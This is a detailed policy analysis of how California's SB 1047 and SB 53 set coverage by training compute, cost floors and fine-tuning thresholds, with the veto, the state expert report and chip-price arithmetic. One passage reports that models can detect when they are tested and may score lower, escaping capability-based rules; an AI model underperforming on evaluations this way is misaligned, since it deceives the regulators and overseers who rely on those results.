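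Two weeks after Wiener deleted the clause, an Assembly committee tried to solve the same problem differently. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the June 18 hearing, says that better data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm. It also says that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, in which case testing them all would overwhelm the Division. The committee's amendments therefore directed the Division to update the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, so that the law would apply to the models posing the greatest risk. The Division would consider capability when setting the threshold, but developers would only have to count operations.

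The same amendments abolished the limited duty exemption. The Senate committee's staff had rejected the coalition's argument that the exemption put developers in an impossible position, but the Assembly committee's staff accepted it. The Assembly staff also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above the threshold as risky. If the equivalent-capability clause had still been in the bill once the exemption was gone, start-ups would have had much better reason to fear it, because a small company with a covered model could no longer have claimed the exemption by pointing to a stronger model.

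The Division's new power was also limited because, as the Assembly committee's staff noted, the Division could not change the $100 million minimum. It could exempt many models by raising the threshold to 10^27 operations, but lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have had almost no effect, since training a model of that size cost only about $10 million at 2024 prices. The legislature would have had to pass another bill to cover such a model.

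## What did the $100 million cost floor do to SB 1047's reach?

Amendments on June 5, 2024, added the cost floor to SB 1047 and removed the equivalent-capability clause. The floor remained in the final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Under that version, a newly trained model would have been covered only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have reasonably estimated that cost using average cloud prices on the date training began. From January 2026, the dollar amount would have risen each year with California's consumer price index.

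Because the test used market prices, a company with its own data centers could not escape the law by reporting low internal costs. Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million. The June 5 text used prices "at the time of training", which left it unclear which price applied if prices moved during a run that lasted months. This was later changed to "at the start of training", so a developer could work out before training, when its first duties fell due, whether the law applied.

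The maximum fines also depended on the market price of computing. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 percent of the price of the computing used to train the model, so it was at least $10 million for any newly trained covered model.

### The price at which the floor takes over

The floor made a difference only if 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million. Whether they did depends mostly on the rental price of chips. With 16-bit numbers and at a typical 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The number of chip-hours is then:

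10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

At $1.44 per chip-hour, this comes to $100 million. At any higher price, the floor is redundant, because every model above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million anyway. At a lower price, the floor replaces 10^26 as the real threshold:

real threshold = 10^26 × ($1.44 ÷ price per chip-hour)

Each time the price halves, the amount of computing that a developer can use without being covered doubles.

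| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Real threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $2.88 | $200 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $0.72 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| $0.36 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |

Mowshowitz wrote in June 2024 that the 10^26 requirement was effectively "dead", and that the cost of that much computing would probably drop below $100 million before the end of the year.

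### Clark's estimates and the rental market of 2026

Mowshowitz relied on estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations on H100s would cost $69.4 million in March 2024. He assumed a bulk rental price of $2 an hour and the usual 40 percent of peak speed, but he also assumed that the developer would train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and which an H100 processes about twice as fast. The run would then take 35 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, so it would cost less than $100 million at any rental price below $2.88 an hour, instead of below $1.44.

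SB 1047 counted every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training could therefore perform the same number of operations for half the money, and its training cost might drop below the $100 million floor.

On Nvidia's older A100 chip, which has no 8-bit mode of this kind, Clark's estimate was $119 million, though Mowshowitz quoted it as $110 million. Clark also suggested multiplying the estimates by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which brings the H100 figure to $104 million. The bill did not specify whether computing lost in a crash counted as computing used to train the model. The chip's speed is also easy to get wrong. Clark points out that the highest speed on Nvidia's datasheet is double the right one, because it assumes a shortcut that developers generally can't use in training. A company that used that speed would have estimated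 its cost at $35 million.

The H100 came out in 2022, but renting one in 2026 cost more than Clark's $2 an hour. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the price on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 an hour to $3.28 in the month to September 7. The article attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which sent buyers back to the old ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53.

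| Source of the price | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Cost of 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, March 2024 | $2.00 | $139 million | $69 million |
| Ornn, early August 2026 | $2.69 | $187 million | $93 million |
| Ornn, September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | $228 million | $114 million |
| Transaction index, October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 million | $95 million |
| Advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | $245 million | $123 million |

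For a developer training with 16-bit numbers, the floor would have been redundant at all of these prices. With 8-bit numbers, its effect depends on which price counts as the "average market price", a term the bill left undefined. A model trained with just over 10^26 operations in October 2026 would not have been covered at the transaction price but would have been at the advertised price. The start date could have mattered just as much, since at Ornn's prices such a run would have cost less than $100 million if it began in early August and more if it began in early September. The inflation adjustment would probably have raised the floor by only a few million dollars by then, too little to change any of these results.

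Still, at the lowest of the 2026 prices and with 8-bit training, $100 million would have bought about 1.07 × 10^26 operations, just above the bill's compute threshold of 10^26. So at H100 prices, the cost floor would have exempted almost no models in 2026 that the compute test didn't already exempt.

H100 prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of frontier training because the leading developers use newer chips. Mowshowitz noted that Clark expected Nvidia's next generation to make computing much cheaper. In September 2026, the B200, one of those newer chips, rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn, slightly more than twice the price of an H100, so it lowers the cost per operation only if it does more than twice the useful work. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply late in the year. Mowshowitz was right that the floor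 would weaken the bill whenever computing got cheaper, but he expected a steadier fall in prices than the rental market has shown.

### Fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune models that others have built, so SB 1047 needed a rule for when responsibility passed from the original developer to the company that fine-tuned the model. The early drafts had no such rule. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's biggest flaw, because a company that published a model could have remained liable for a very different one that someone else trained from it.

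The rule changed twice after Senator Wiener added it:

| Version in 2024 | Fine-tuning needed to shift responsibility | Minimum cost of the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| June 5 | More than 25 percent of the original training compute | None |
| June 18 committee amendments | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | None |
| August amendments | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | More than $10 million |

Under the June 5 rule, others needed to know how much computing the original developer had used, so the bill required developers who allowed fine-tuning to provide enough information to work this out. Mowshowitz described this as disclosing their operation count "so we can divide by four".

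Replacing the 25 percent threshold for fine-tuning with a fixed number changed who would have been responsible for adapted versions of the largest models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the smallest the bill could cover, 25 percent is 2.5 × 10^25, close to the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, 25 percent is 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed threshold. A company that fine-tuned this larger model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been a developer with its own duties under the fixed rule, but the original developer would have stayed responsible under the percentage rule.

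The original developer was responsible for the safety of a fine-tuned model until someone used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could meet this responsibility with such a high threshold, writing that it was "not clear that this is possible". They cited leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI also reported that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training.

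Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the same ratio applies to operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, one 65-millionth is about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, which a single H100 can perform in roughly an hour and which is one 20-millionth of the threshold.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change in behavior can be as harmless as a new tone of voice, and 100 examples are unlikely to teach a model to design a weapon. But a little fine-tuning might be enough to make a model stop refusing requests it could already help with. The bill's drafters could not solve this by lowering the threshold to cover such fine-tuning, because that would have imposed the full duties of a frontier developer on anyone who spent a few dollars adapting a covered model. The staff hoped that a state agency would adjust the threshold as evidence came in.

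The August amendments then limited what the agency could do. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin describes the new $10 million minimum as permanent protection for the open-source community. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. On July 19, a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) still described the rule without a dollar amount.

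The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning had no immediate effect. Fine-tuning at the original threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic. That costs about $42 million at $2 an hour, and would cost less than $10 million only if an hour cost less than 48 cents. The minimum did reassure small developers about the future, because it limited the effect of lowering the threshold. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so if the agency had cut the threshold to about a quarter of its original level, further cuts would have had no effect.

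Calvin also explains that a company took on duties only if its own fine-tuning reached the threshold. Otherwise, someone who downloaded an open model that had already been fine-tuned several times might have crossed the threshold without knowing it. The rule had an obvious loophole, since three companies could each add 2 × 10^25 operations to the same model without any of them reaching the threshold. Calvin answered that ordinary legal principles would stop companies from coordinating to evade the law.

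The final text also seems to contain a drafting error. The original developer had to guard against dangers from a "covered model derivative". That term included a fine-tuned copy if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $1,000, the kind of cheap modification that worried the committee's staff. The drafters can hardly have meant this. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified version of a covered model as a derivative, and a court might have agreed, because the bill called for a liberal reading in line with its purposes. The developer's safety protocol also had to address the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning of any size.

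### Who could change the numbers

The June committee amendments gave the proposed Frontier Model Division the power to update the compute thresholds. Some critics complained of too much bureaucracy, and the August amendments dropped the Division and gave the power to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments by 11 votes to 3 on August 15, and the full Assembly adopted the new text four days later.

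The agency had to issue new compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after, one for training and one for fine-tuning. If it missed the first deadline, the original numbers stayed in force. It had to consider how much computing had gone into covered models that seemed likely to cause critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, made up mostly of outside experts, had to approve the thresholds.

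In June, the thresholds were supposed to identify the models that posed "the greatest risk" of critical harm. By August, the standard was "significant risk". The earlier wording would have supported raising the threshold as models grew, since older models would no longer be the riskiest. Under the later wording, a model that was dangerous in 2025 and still dangerous in 2030 should have remained covered, no matter how many stronger models had appeared by then.

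But the agency could change only the operation counts. It could not add a benchmark test, designate a particular model or change the dollar amounts. Inside Global Tech and the section-by-section summary both note that the dollar amounts were fixed, and supporters of the bill advertised this. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told journalists that there would "always" be a $100 million threshold for training and a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, adjusted only for inflation.

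The agency could therefore raise the training threshold as far as the evidence justified, but it could usefully lower it only to the amount of compute that $100 million buys. At the October 2026 transaction price, that is about 5 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the agency could have roughly halved the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is slightly more than 10^26 operations, so lowering the threshold would have had no effect.

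Suppose that in 2028 researchers discover that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can help an amateur make a biological weapon. At $2.74 per chip-hour, training it in 16-bit arithmetic costs about $38 million. Even if the agency lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the model would be exempt because it cost less than $100 million to train. The Assembly committee's staff foresaw a similar problem. They wrote that the legislature might have to change the floor if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models proved capable of critical harm. That change could take months, since SB 1047 itself spent almost seven months in the legislature.

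### Weighing the floor

The floor let a small company tell whether the bill applied to it without interpreting benchmarks or predicting how regulators would act, because a company knows whether it is about to spend $100 million on a training run. Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the one thing readers should know about the bill was that it did not apply below $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, apart from some whistleblower protections. He had argued in June that a developer spending over $100 million on one model could hardly claim to be too small to comply.

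Clark's figures suggest that $100 million was a sensible floor in 2024. Very few companies had spent that much on a single model, but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that the French start-up Mistral was one of them. A $10 million floor would have done little to exempt such companies.

It was also valuable that the agency could not lower the floor. If it could have, a start-up would have had to worry about what regulators might do in 2027 or 2030, and Wiener's promise would have depended on their leaving the floor alone. New York's legislators evidently saw some merit in cost floors, since they put dollar minimums in the RAISE Act as first passed.

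The main argument against the floor is that $100 million buys a more capable model each year. The price of an operation tends to fall over the long run, even if rental prices sometimes rise, and better methods get more performance from each operation. Suppose that $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations at the start, that the price then halves every two years, and that the number of operations needed for a given level of performance halves every year. After four years, $100 million buys 4 × 10^26 operations, and each one achieves as much as 16 did before. Without being covered, a developer could then train a model that would have taken 6.4 × 10^27 operations with the original methods, 64 times the original threshold.

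A threshold of 10^26 operations alone also weakens as methods improve, which would account for a factor of 16 in this example. The cost floor accounts for the remaining factor of 4.

The inflation adjustment would have made this slightly worse. At 3 percent a year, the floor would rise by about 13 percent over those four years, even as computing became cheaper. The consumer price index mostly reflects prices such as rent and groceries, which have no bearing on how dangerous a model is. The index is reasonable for a rule about which companies can afford to comply, which better describes the floor's purpose.

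The drafters could have indexed the floor to the price of computing instead. The floor would then have corresponded to a fixed number of operations, and the bill already had a threshold in operations. The floor could give small companies extra protection only by exempting larger models as computing got cheaper, whether or not those models were safe.

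## What did the Governor's veto and the state's expert report say about compute thresholds?

The version of SB 1047 that reached Governor Newsom covered newly trained models based only on the number of operations used to train them and the cost of those operations. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and gave this as one of his main reasons. The same day, he announced that three academics would help the state find a better approach. Their final report, published in June 2025, advised legislators not to rely on training compute alone, but left them to decide what to combine it with.

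### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that it was "key to the debate" whether a law should base its threshold on the cost and number of computations behind a model, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

The Governor objected that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

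These objections call for different laws. If small models can be dangerous, a law needs some test of what models can do. If the danger lies in how people use them, the law should apply mainly to the hospital or power company that deploys a model rather than to its developer. Newsom didn't choose between the two. The objection about use is a rather poor fit for the harms SB 1047 targeted, because someone who gets help with a chemical weapon from a general chatbot isn't working in a setting that a regulator could have labeled high-risk beforehand.

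Newsom's objection about small models is stronger, but an earlier draft had partly met it with an equivalent-capability clause that could have covered them. Senator Wiener deleted that clause less than four months before the veto, partly to satisfy the bill's critics, and so created the gap that Newsom faulted. The exemption for weaker models, the bill's last comparison of capabilities, was removed soon afterwards.

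Still, the clause would not have fully addressed Newsom's objection, because it compared only general performance and would have missed a small model that excelled only at designing pathogens. President Biden's lower threshold for biological models came closer to addressing it, but SB 1047's drafters had left that threshold out.

SB 1047 would have used both of the approaches that Newsom treated as alternatives, first counting computations and then evaluating risks. The operation count and the cost would only have determined which models needed testing. Senator Wiener's office pointed out in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that developers of the most advanced models would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm.

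Newsom also wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The state agency's power to revise SB 1047's operations threshold would have partly addressed this, but the fixed $100 million cost floor would still have excluded the cheap models that worried him.

### How supporters of the bill replied

Wiener complained that, according to the veto message, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed the governor's views while there was still time to amend the bill. According to *California Blinks*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, he said Newsom's office had not engaged with his as the bill moved through the legislature. Wiener had meanwhile met some of the bill's most vocal opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Stanford professors.

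Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who had criticized the June amendments, did not believe Newsom's explanation. Earlier in September, Newsom had told a conference that the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models, because it would have worried the industry more. He quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who noted that the bill excluded small models in order to exclude small companies. Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", though Newsom had suggested in his message that small models might need more attention.

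Mowshowitz inferred Newsom's motives from circumstantial evidence alone. Newsom could have held both views without contradiction if he wanted to regulate particular risky uses but place few restrictions on developing models.

Mowshowitz thought that rules about how AI is used would be worse for everyone. He argued that a sufficiently capable general model can be put to almost any use, and that nobody can enforce limits on its use once the developer publishes it for download. He also argued that such rules would burden every business that deploys AI, including the start-ups that opponents of SB 1047 wanted to protect. The policy writer Dean Ball shared this second concern, citing an existing California requirement that would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI.

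Mowshowitz quoted Ashwinee Panda, who called Newsom's point about small models "remarkably prescient" because more people were learning to copy the leading companies' distillation methods, which would give small models some of the abilities of large ones.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, defended the use of compute in more detail. It proposed testing every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities and restricting only those the tests showed to be dangerous. If tests of one generation of models found nothing alarming, regulators could raise the threshold for the next. Without a threshold, it argued, every developer would have to run expensive tests, including thousands on models that obviously posed no risk.

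This is a good argument for using compute to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, because the largest models will probably acquire it first. The argument is less helpful once smaller models acquire the same ability, a problem the article deliberately sets aside. The article does mention SB 1047's deleted clause as one way to cover models whose ability depends less on training compute. It calls the clause "a bit of a fudge" but says fudges are sometimes necessary in such a fast-moving industry.

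### The Joint California Policy Working Group

The three academics were Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), Governor Newsom's office asked for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, meaning a study of where their capabilities and risks were heading.

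They became the leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In December, their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) promised a draft early in 2025 and a final version by the summer. The draft came out on March 18, according to Governor Newsom's office in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). It drew more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The group published the final version on June 17, according to the office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

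*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) focuses on foundation models and on what their developers should disclose, what they should let outsiders test, and what they should report when something goes wrong. Mowshowitz had taken Li's involvement as a sign that California would regulate uses instead of models, but the group did not recommend this. The report neither supports nor opposes any particular bill.

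The state's expert report could not project AI progress precisely enough to settle on a compute threshold. It relies on an international scientific report by 96 experts, who disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The experts did estimate that the computation used to train the most advanced models was growing about fourfold a year. According to Wiener, the largest training runs in early 2024 used 10^25 operations. At that growth rate, the largest runs would reach 10^26 in about 20 months, so a threshold of 10^26 would probably start to cover them by late 2025.

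### Four kinds of threshold

The report's section on scoping, its term for deciding whom a law covers, starts from the principle that a law's burdens should be proportionate to the risk. Thresholds are the usual way to achieve this. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because risk rises gradually and the law has to draw a line. Thresholds also favor criteria that are easy to measure.

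Bommasani and colleagues divide the possible thresholds for AI into four types. The table lists their examples, including rules from other areas of law, and the strengths and weaknesses they discuss.

| Family | What a law could measure | Comparable rule elsewhere | Merit | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees, revenue | Firms with up to 10 employees are exempt from some injury records | Can spare small companies | Misses small companies with powerful models and covers large ones just trying out AI |
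| Cost-level | Training compute, money, data, energy | Factories need permits above 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year | Developers can estimate compute before training | Compute is a weak guide to risk and needs frequent updating |
| Model-level | Scores on tests, such as finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Matches concerns about misuse | Results come only after training, and few evaluations are trusted |
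| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The EU scrutinizes platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | Matches concerns about widespread harm | Data come only after release, and developers of open models may lack them |

The pollution comparison is loose because tons of pollutant measure something harmful that a factory releases. They are therefore more like a test of a model's dangerous abilities than a count of the operations used to train it.

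The state's expert report recommends, as a default, choosing the threshold that matches the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, they can classify models by how they perform on tests of those capabilities. If they are worried about large-scale disruption, they can look at how many people and businesses depend on a model.

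By this standard, SB 1047 should have had a model-level threshold, because its purpose was to prevent catastrophic misuse. But the authors add that practical considerations complicate the choice, starting with when each quantity becomes known. A company knows its training compute first, its test results later and its number of users only after release. Companies can prepare if they know early that a law will cover them, and some duties make no sense if coverage is decided late. For instance, it would be unreasonable to expect a developer to handle its training data in a certain way if it learns only after release that the law applies.

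SB 1047's duties began before training, which favored a compute threshold over one based on capability. Timing matters less for many of the measures that Bommasani and colleagues recommend. A company publishes its test results when it releases a model and reports accidents after that, so a capability threshold could take effect in time for both.

The expert report also considers how easily a quantity can be measured and whether outsiders can check it. It warns against letting companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, citing research on an earlier New York AI policy as evidence that this can leave a law with little effect. Compute is easier to measure because there are fairly authoritative methods for counting operations. Whether it is also easier to verify is less clear, because outside testers with access to a model can repeat a risk evaluation, whereas checking an operation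 count may require monitoring the developer's computers.

### The verdict on training compute

Bommasani and colleagues write that cost-level thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". One reason they give is that training methods are steadily improving, a point already raised in the debate over SB 1047. They also argue that training compute indicates little about risk because it doesn't reflect how a developer releases a model or how widely people use it. They add that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, currently use very different amounts of compute.

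Two recent developments strengthened their doubts. Developers were getting better results by letting models compute for longer while answering a question, a technique called inference scaling, which doesn't count as training compute. They were also using more distillation and more training data generated by other models, which makes it hard to decide which operations to count. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to generate text with one model and then 8 × 10^25 to train another on it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, over the American threshold, if the text generation counts, and 8 × 10^25 if it doesn't.

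California's experts define frontier models as the most capable foundation models, and their list for March 2025 includes QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has about 32 billion parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb, Alibaba would have needed to train it on about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is about 33 times as many tokens as Meta used for its much larger Llama 3.1 405B. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore almost certainly not have covered QwQ-32B.

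The state's expert report concludes that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had reached much the same conclusion in February in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Bommasani and colleagues use the phrase "most attractive option" only to compare compute with other cost-level measures, such as money spent or the size of the training data, which are hard to compare across developers. They do not say that compute is better than testing a model or counting its users. The report is easy to misread on this point, and Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says more generally that compute thresholds may be the "most attractive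 option" for policymakers.

They also describe SB 1047 as using a $100 million threshold, without mentioning its threshold of 10^26 operations. The omission matters little to their argument because both are cost-level tests. Wiener combined them, but he was still relying on what went into a model.

### Tests of capability and impact

Bommasani and colleagues view thresholds based on risk evaluations and on a model's observed impact more favorably. They call these thresholds "promising" because they measure what safety laws are meant to control, but they see practical difficulties. Nobody had settled which evaluations were trustworthy enough for their results to have legal consequences. They suggest learning from the tests that the American and British AI safety institutes were running before companies released new models. They also suggest building on companies' own safety frameworks, which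 set out the capabilities that should trigger extra precautions, and using third-party audits to keep standards consistent.

The report also says that scores on multiple-choice exams written for people may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice, which counts against the kind of general benchmarks that SB 1047's deleted clause relied on. It adds that models can often detect when they are being tested, so their results may understate the harm they could do after release. Under a capability-based trigger, a model that performed worse during tests could fall outside the law entirely.

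Yet the report relies on capability tests to argue that the danger had grown since the veto. It notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one evaluation, and that Anthropic decided to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Operation counts could not have provided this evidence. Companies were already basing safety decisions on such tests, even though the tests lacked the agreed standards that a statute would need.

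Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to change the metric as well as the threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed changes only to the threshold. They cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of a more flexible law. Under the Act, regulators can consider not only the operation count but also a model's benchmark results, its energy consumption or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss.

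### What changed after the draft

Commenters on the March draft agreed that thresholds should adapt over time and that compute thresholds have significant flaws. Some still called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly.

In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues moved toward the critics. By their own account, they strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on training compute and put more emphasis on updating thresholds. They also added references to distillation, more efficient algorithms and the difficulty of regulating models derived from other models. They now noted that a model's impact can depend as much on how people use it as on how many people use it, for example if employers use it to decide whom to hire.

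Arnold and Bernardo (2025), staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, were among those who wanted to keep compute thresholds. Their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reflect their own views and not the Institute's. They argued that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, just as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no more natural than one of 66. They considered compute a good first filter because it is clear, hard to evade and closely related to advanced capabilities. They thought this remained true despite inference scaling, because a model with more training compute still tends to do better when two models use the same amount of computation to produce an answer.

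LawAI staff asked the group to recommend combining compute thresholds with capability evaluations, which track risk more closely and don't go out of date as quickly. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues summarize the staff's comments in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (2025), which calls such evaluations "a particularly promising complement" to compute.

SB 1047's early drafts had covered a model if it met either a compute test or a capability test. With compute as a first filter, a model must pass both stages before the strictest duties apply:

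training compute > threshold, **and** evaluations show a dangerous capability

The filter spares large harmless models but doesn't address Newsom's concern about small dangerous ones, because nobody is required to test a model below the threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold and rely on the evaluations to exempt harmless models, but more companies would then have to pay for tests.

Arnold and Bernardo mainly asked that the law provide for updates. They feared that legislators would omit this unless someone championed it, because companies dislike surprises and legislators worry about agencies extending a law beyond its purpose. To address these concerns, they suggested reviews on a fixed schedule, an updating agency with enough expertise and a clause limiting what the agency could change. The clause might, for example, restrict updates to the most advanced models in at least one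 domain, which would still allow updates to cover a specialized biological model that general benchmarks would miss.

They cited SB 1047 as a warning, writing that its final draft had no updating mechanism apart from the inflation adjustment. This is correct only for the dollar amounts, because the bill also gave a state agency power over the compute threshold, as a news release distributed by Publicnow (2024) had described shortly before the veto.

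They also recommended ways to narrow a law without moving its threshold. Legislators could exempt small businesses, impose lighter duties on some developers than on others, or release a model from certain requirements if it had caused no trouble after months of use. Wiener deleted a capability test from SB 1047 because of fears about start-ups. He could instead have kept the test and exempted start-ups, although the bill would then not have covered a dangerous model from a start-up.

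The final report reflects these comments only in part. It presents compute as an initial filter and stresses updating thresholds, but it does not specifically recommend capability evaluations as the second stage. It also leaves out the criteria that Arnold and Bernardo proposed for judging a threshold, such as how closely it tracks risk and how easily companies can get around it.

### The choices left to the legislature

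Bommasani and colleagues did not recommend a specific number of operations or list of evaluations, or say who should update a threshold or how often. A legislator could have followed their advice by using compute to select models for testing and making the heavier duties depend on the results, or by combining compute with the number of users.

The report calls generic developer-level thresholds, such as those based on company size, "generally undesirable". It points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built an influential model despite its small size, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly small by headcount. But it accepts a threshold based on headcount or revenue if the aim is to protect start-ups. Both supporters and opponents of adding a revenue test to a compute threshold could therefore cite the report.

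Wiener's next bill, SB 53, combined compute with revenue. When Newsom signed it in September 2025, his office said that the law built on the report's recommendations (Governor Newsom's office, 2025). In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out smaller models.

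## How did SB 53 arrive at 10^26 operations plus $500 million in revenue?

SB 53's coverage trigger changed four times in 2025. Senator Wiener's first version covered nobody. Later versions used a cost test, then a count of operations, and finally that count combined with company revenue.

| Version | Whom the bill covered | Which models the safety duties concerned |
|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Nobody | None |
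| Early March | Developers of a foundation model with training compute worth at least $100 million | None (whistleblower protections only) |
| July 8 | Developers of a foundation model above 10^26 operations | All of the developer's foundation models |
| July 16 committee amendments | The same developers, if they had over $100 million in revenue | All of the developer's foundation models |
| September 5 (enacted) | All developers of a model above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those over $500 million in revenue | Only models above 10^26 operations |

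### From a cost test to an operation count

The January version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), only declared an intent to create safeguards for frontier models. It mentioned the findings of the governor's working group as a possible basis, but the group had not yet published even a draft.

SB 53's first definition of a "developer", in place by March 5, covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with computing power worth at least $100 million at cloud prices, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). This was essentially SB 1047's cost floor without its operation count. The definition mattered little because the bill only planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute and protected employees who reported dangers. The Senate passed the bill in this narrow form on May 28, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses'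 *SB 53* (2025) records the vote as 37 to 0.

Wiener added the safety duties and replaced the cost test on July 8, three weeks after the working group's final report. The bill now applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, does not name anyone who asked for the switch. The staff write that the bill drew on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report. That report may well have been the reason for the switch, since the group considered operations easier to compare across developers than money. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among those who recommended 10^26, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

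Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, apparently missed the change. In its letter in the July analysis, the group still objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold, partly because the cost of compute keeps changing. It asked for a threshold based on a model's capabilities and how people use it.

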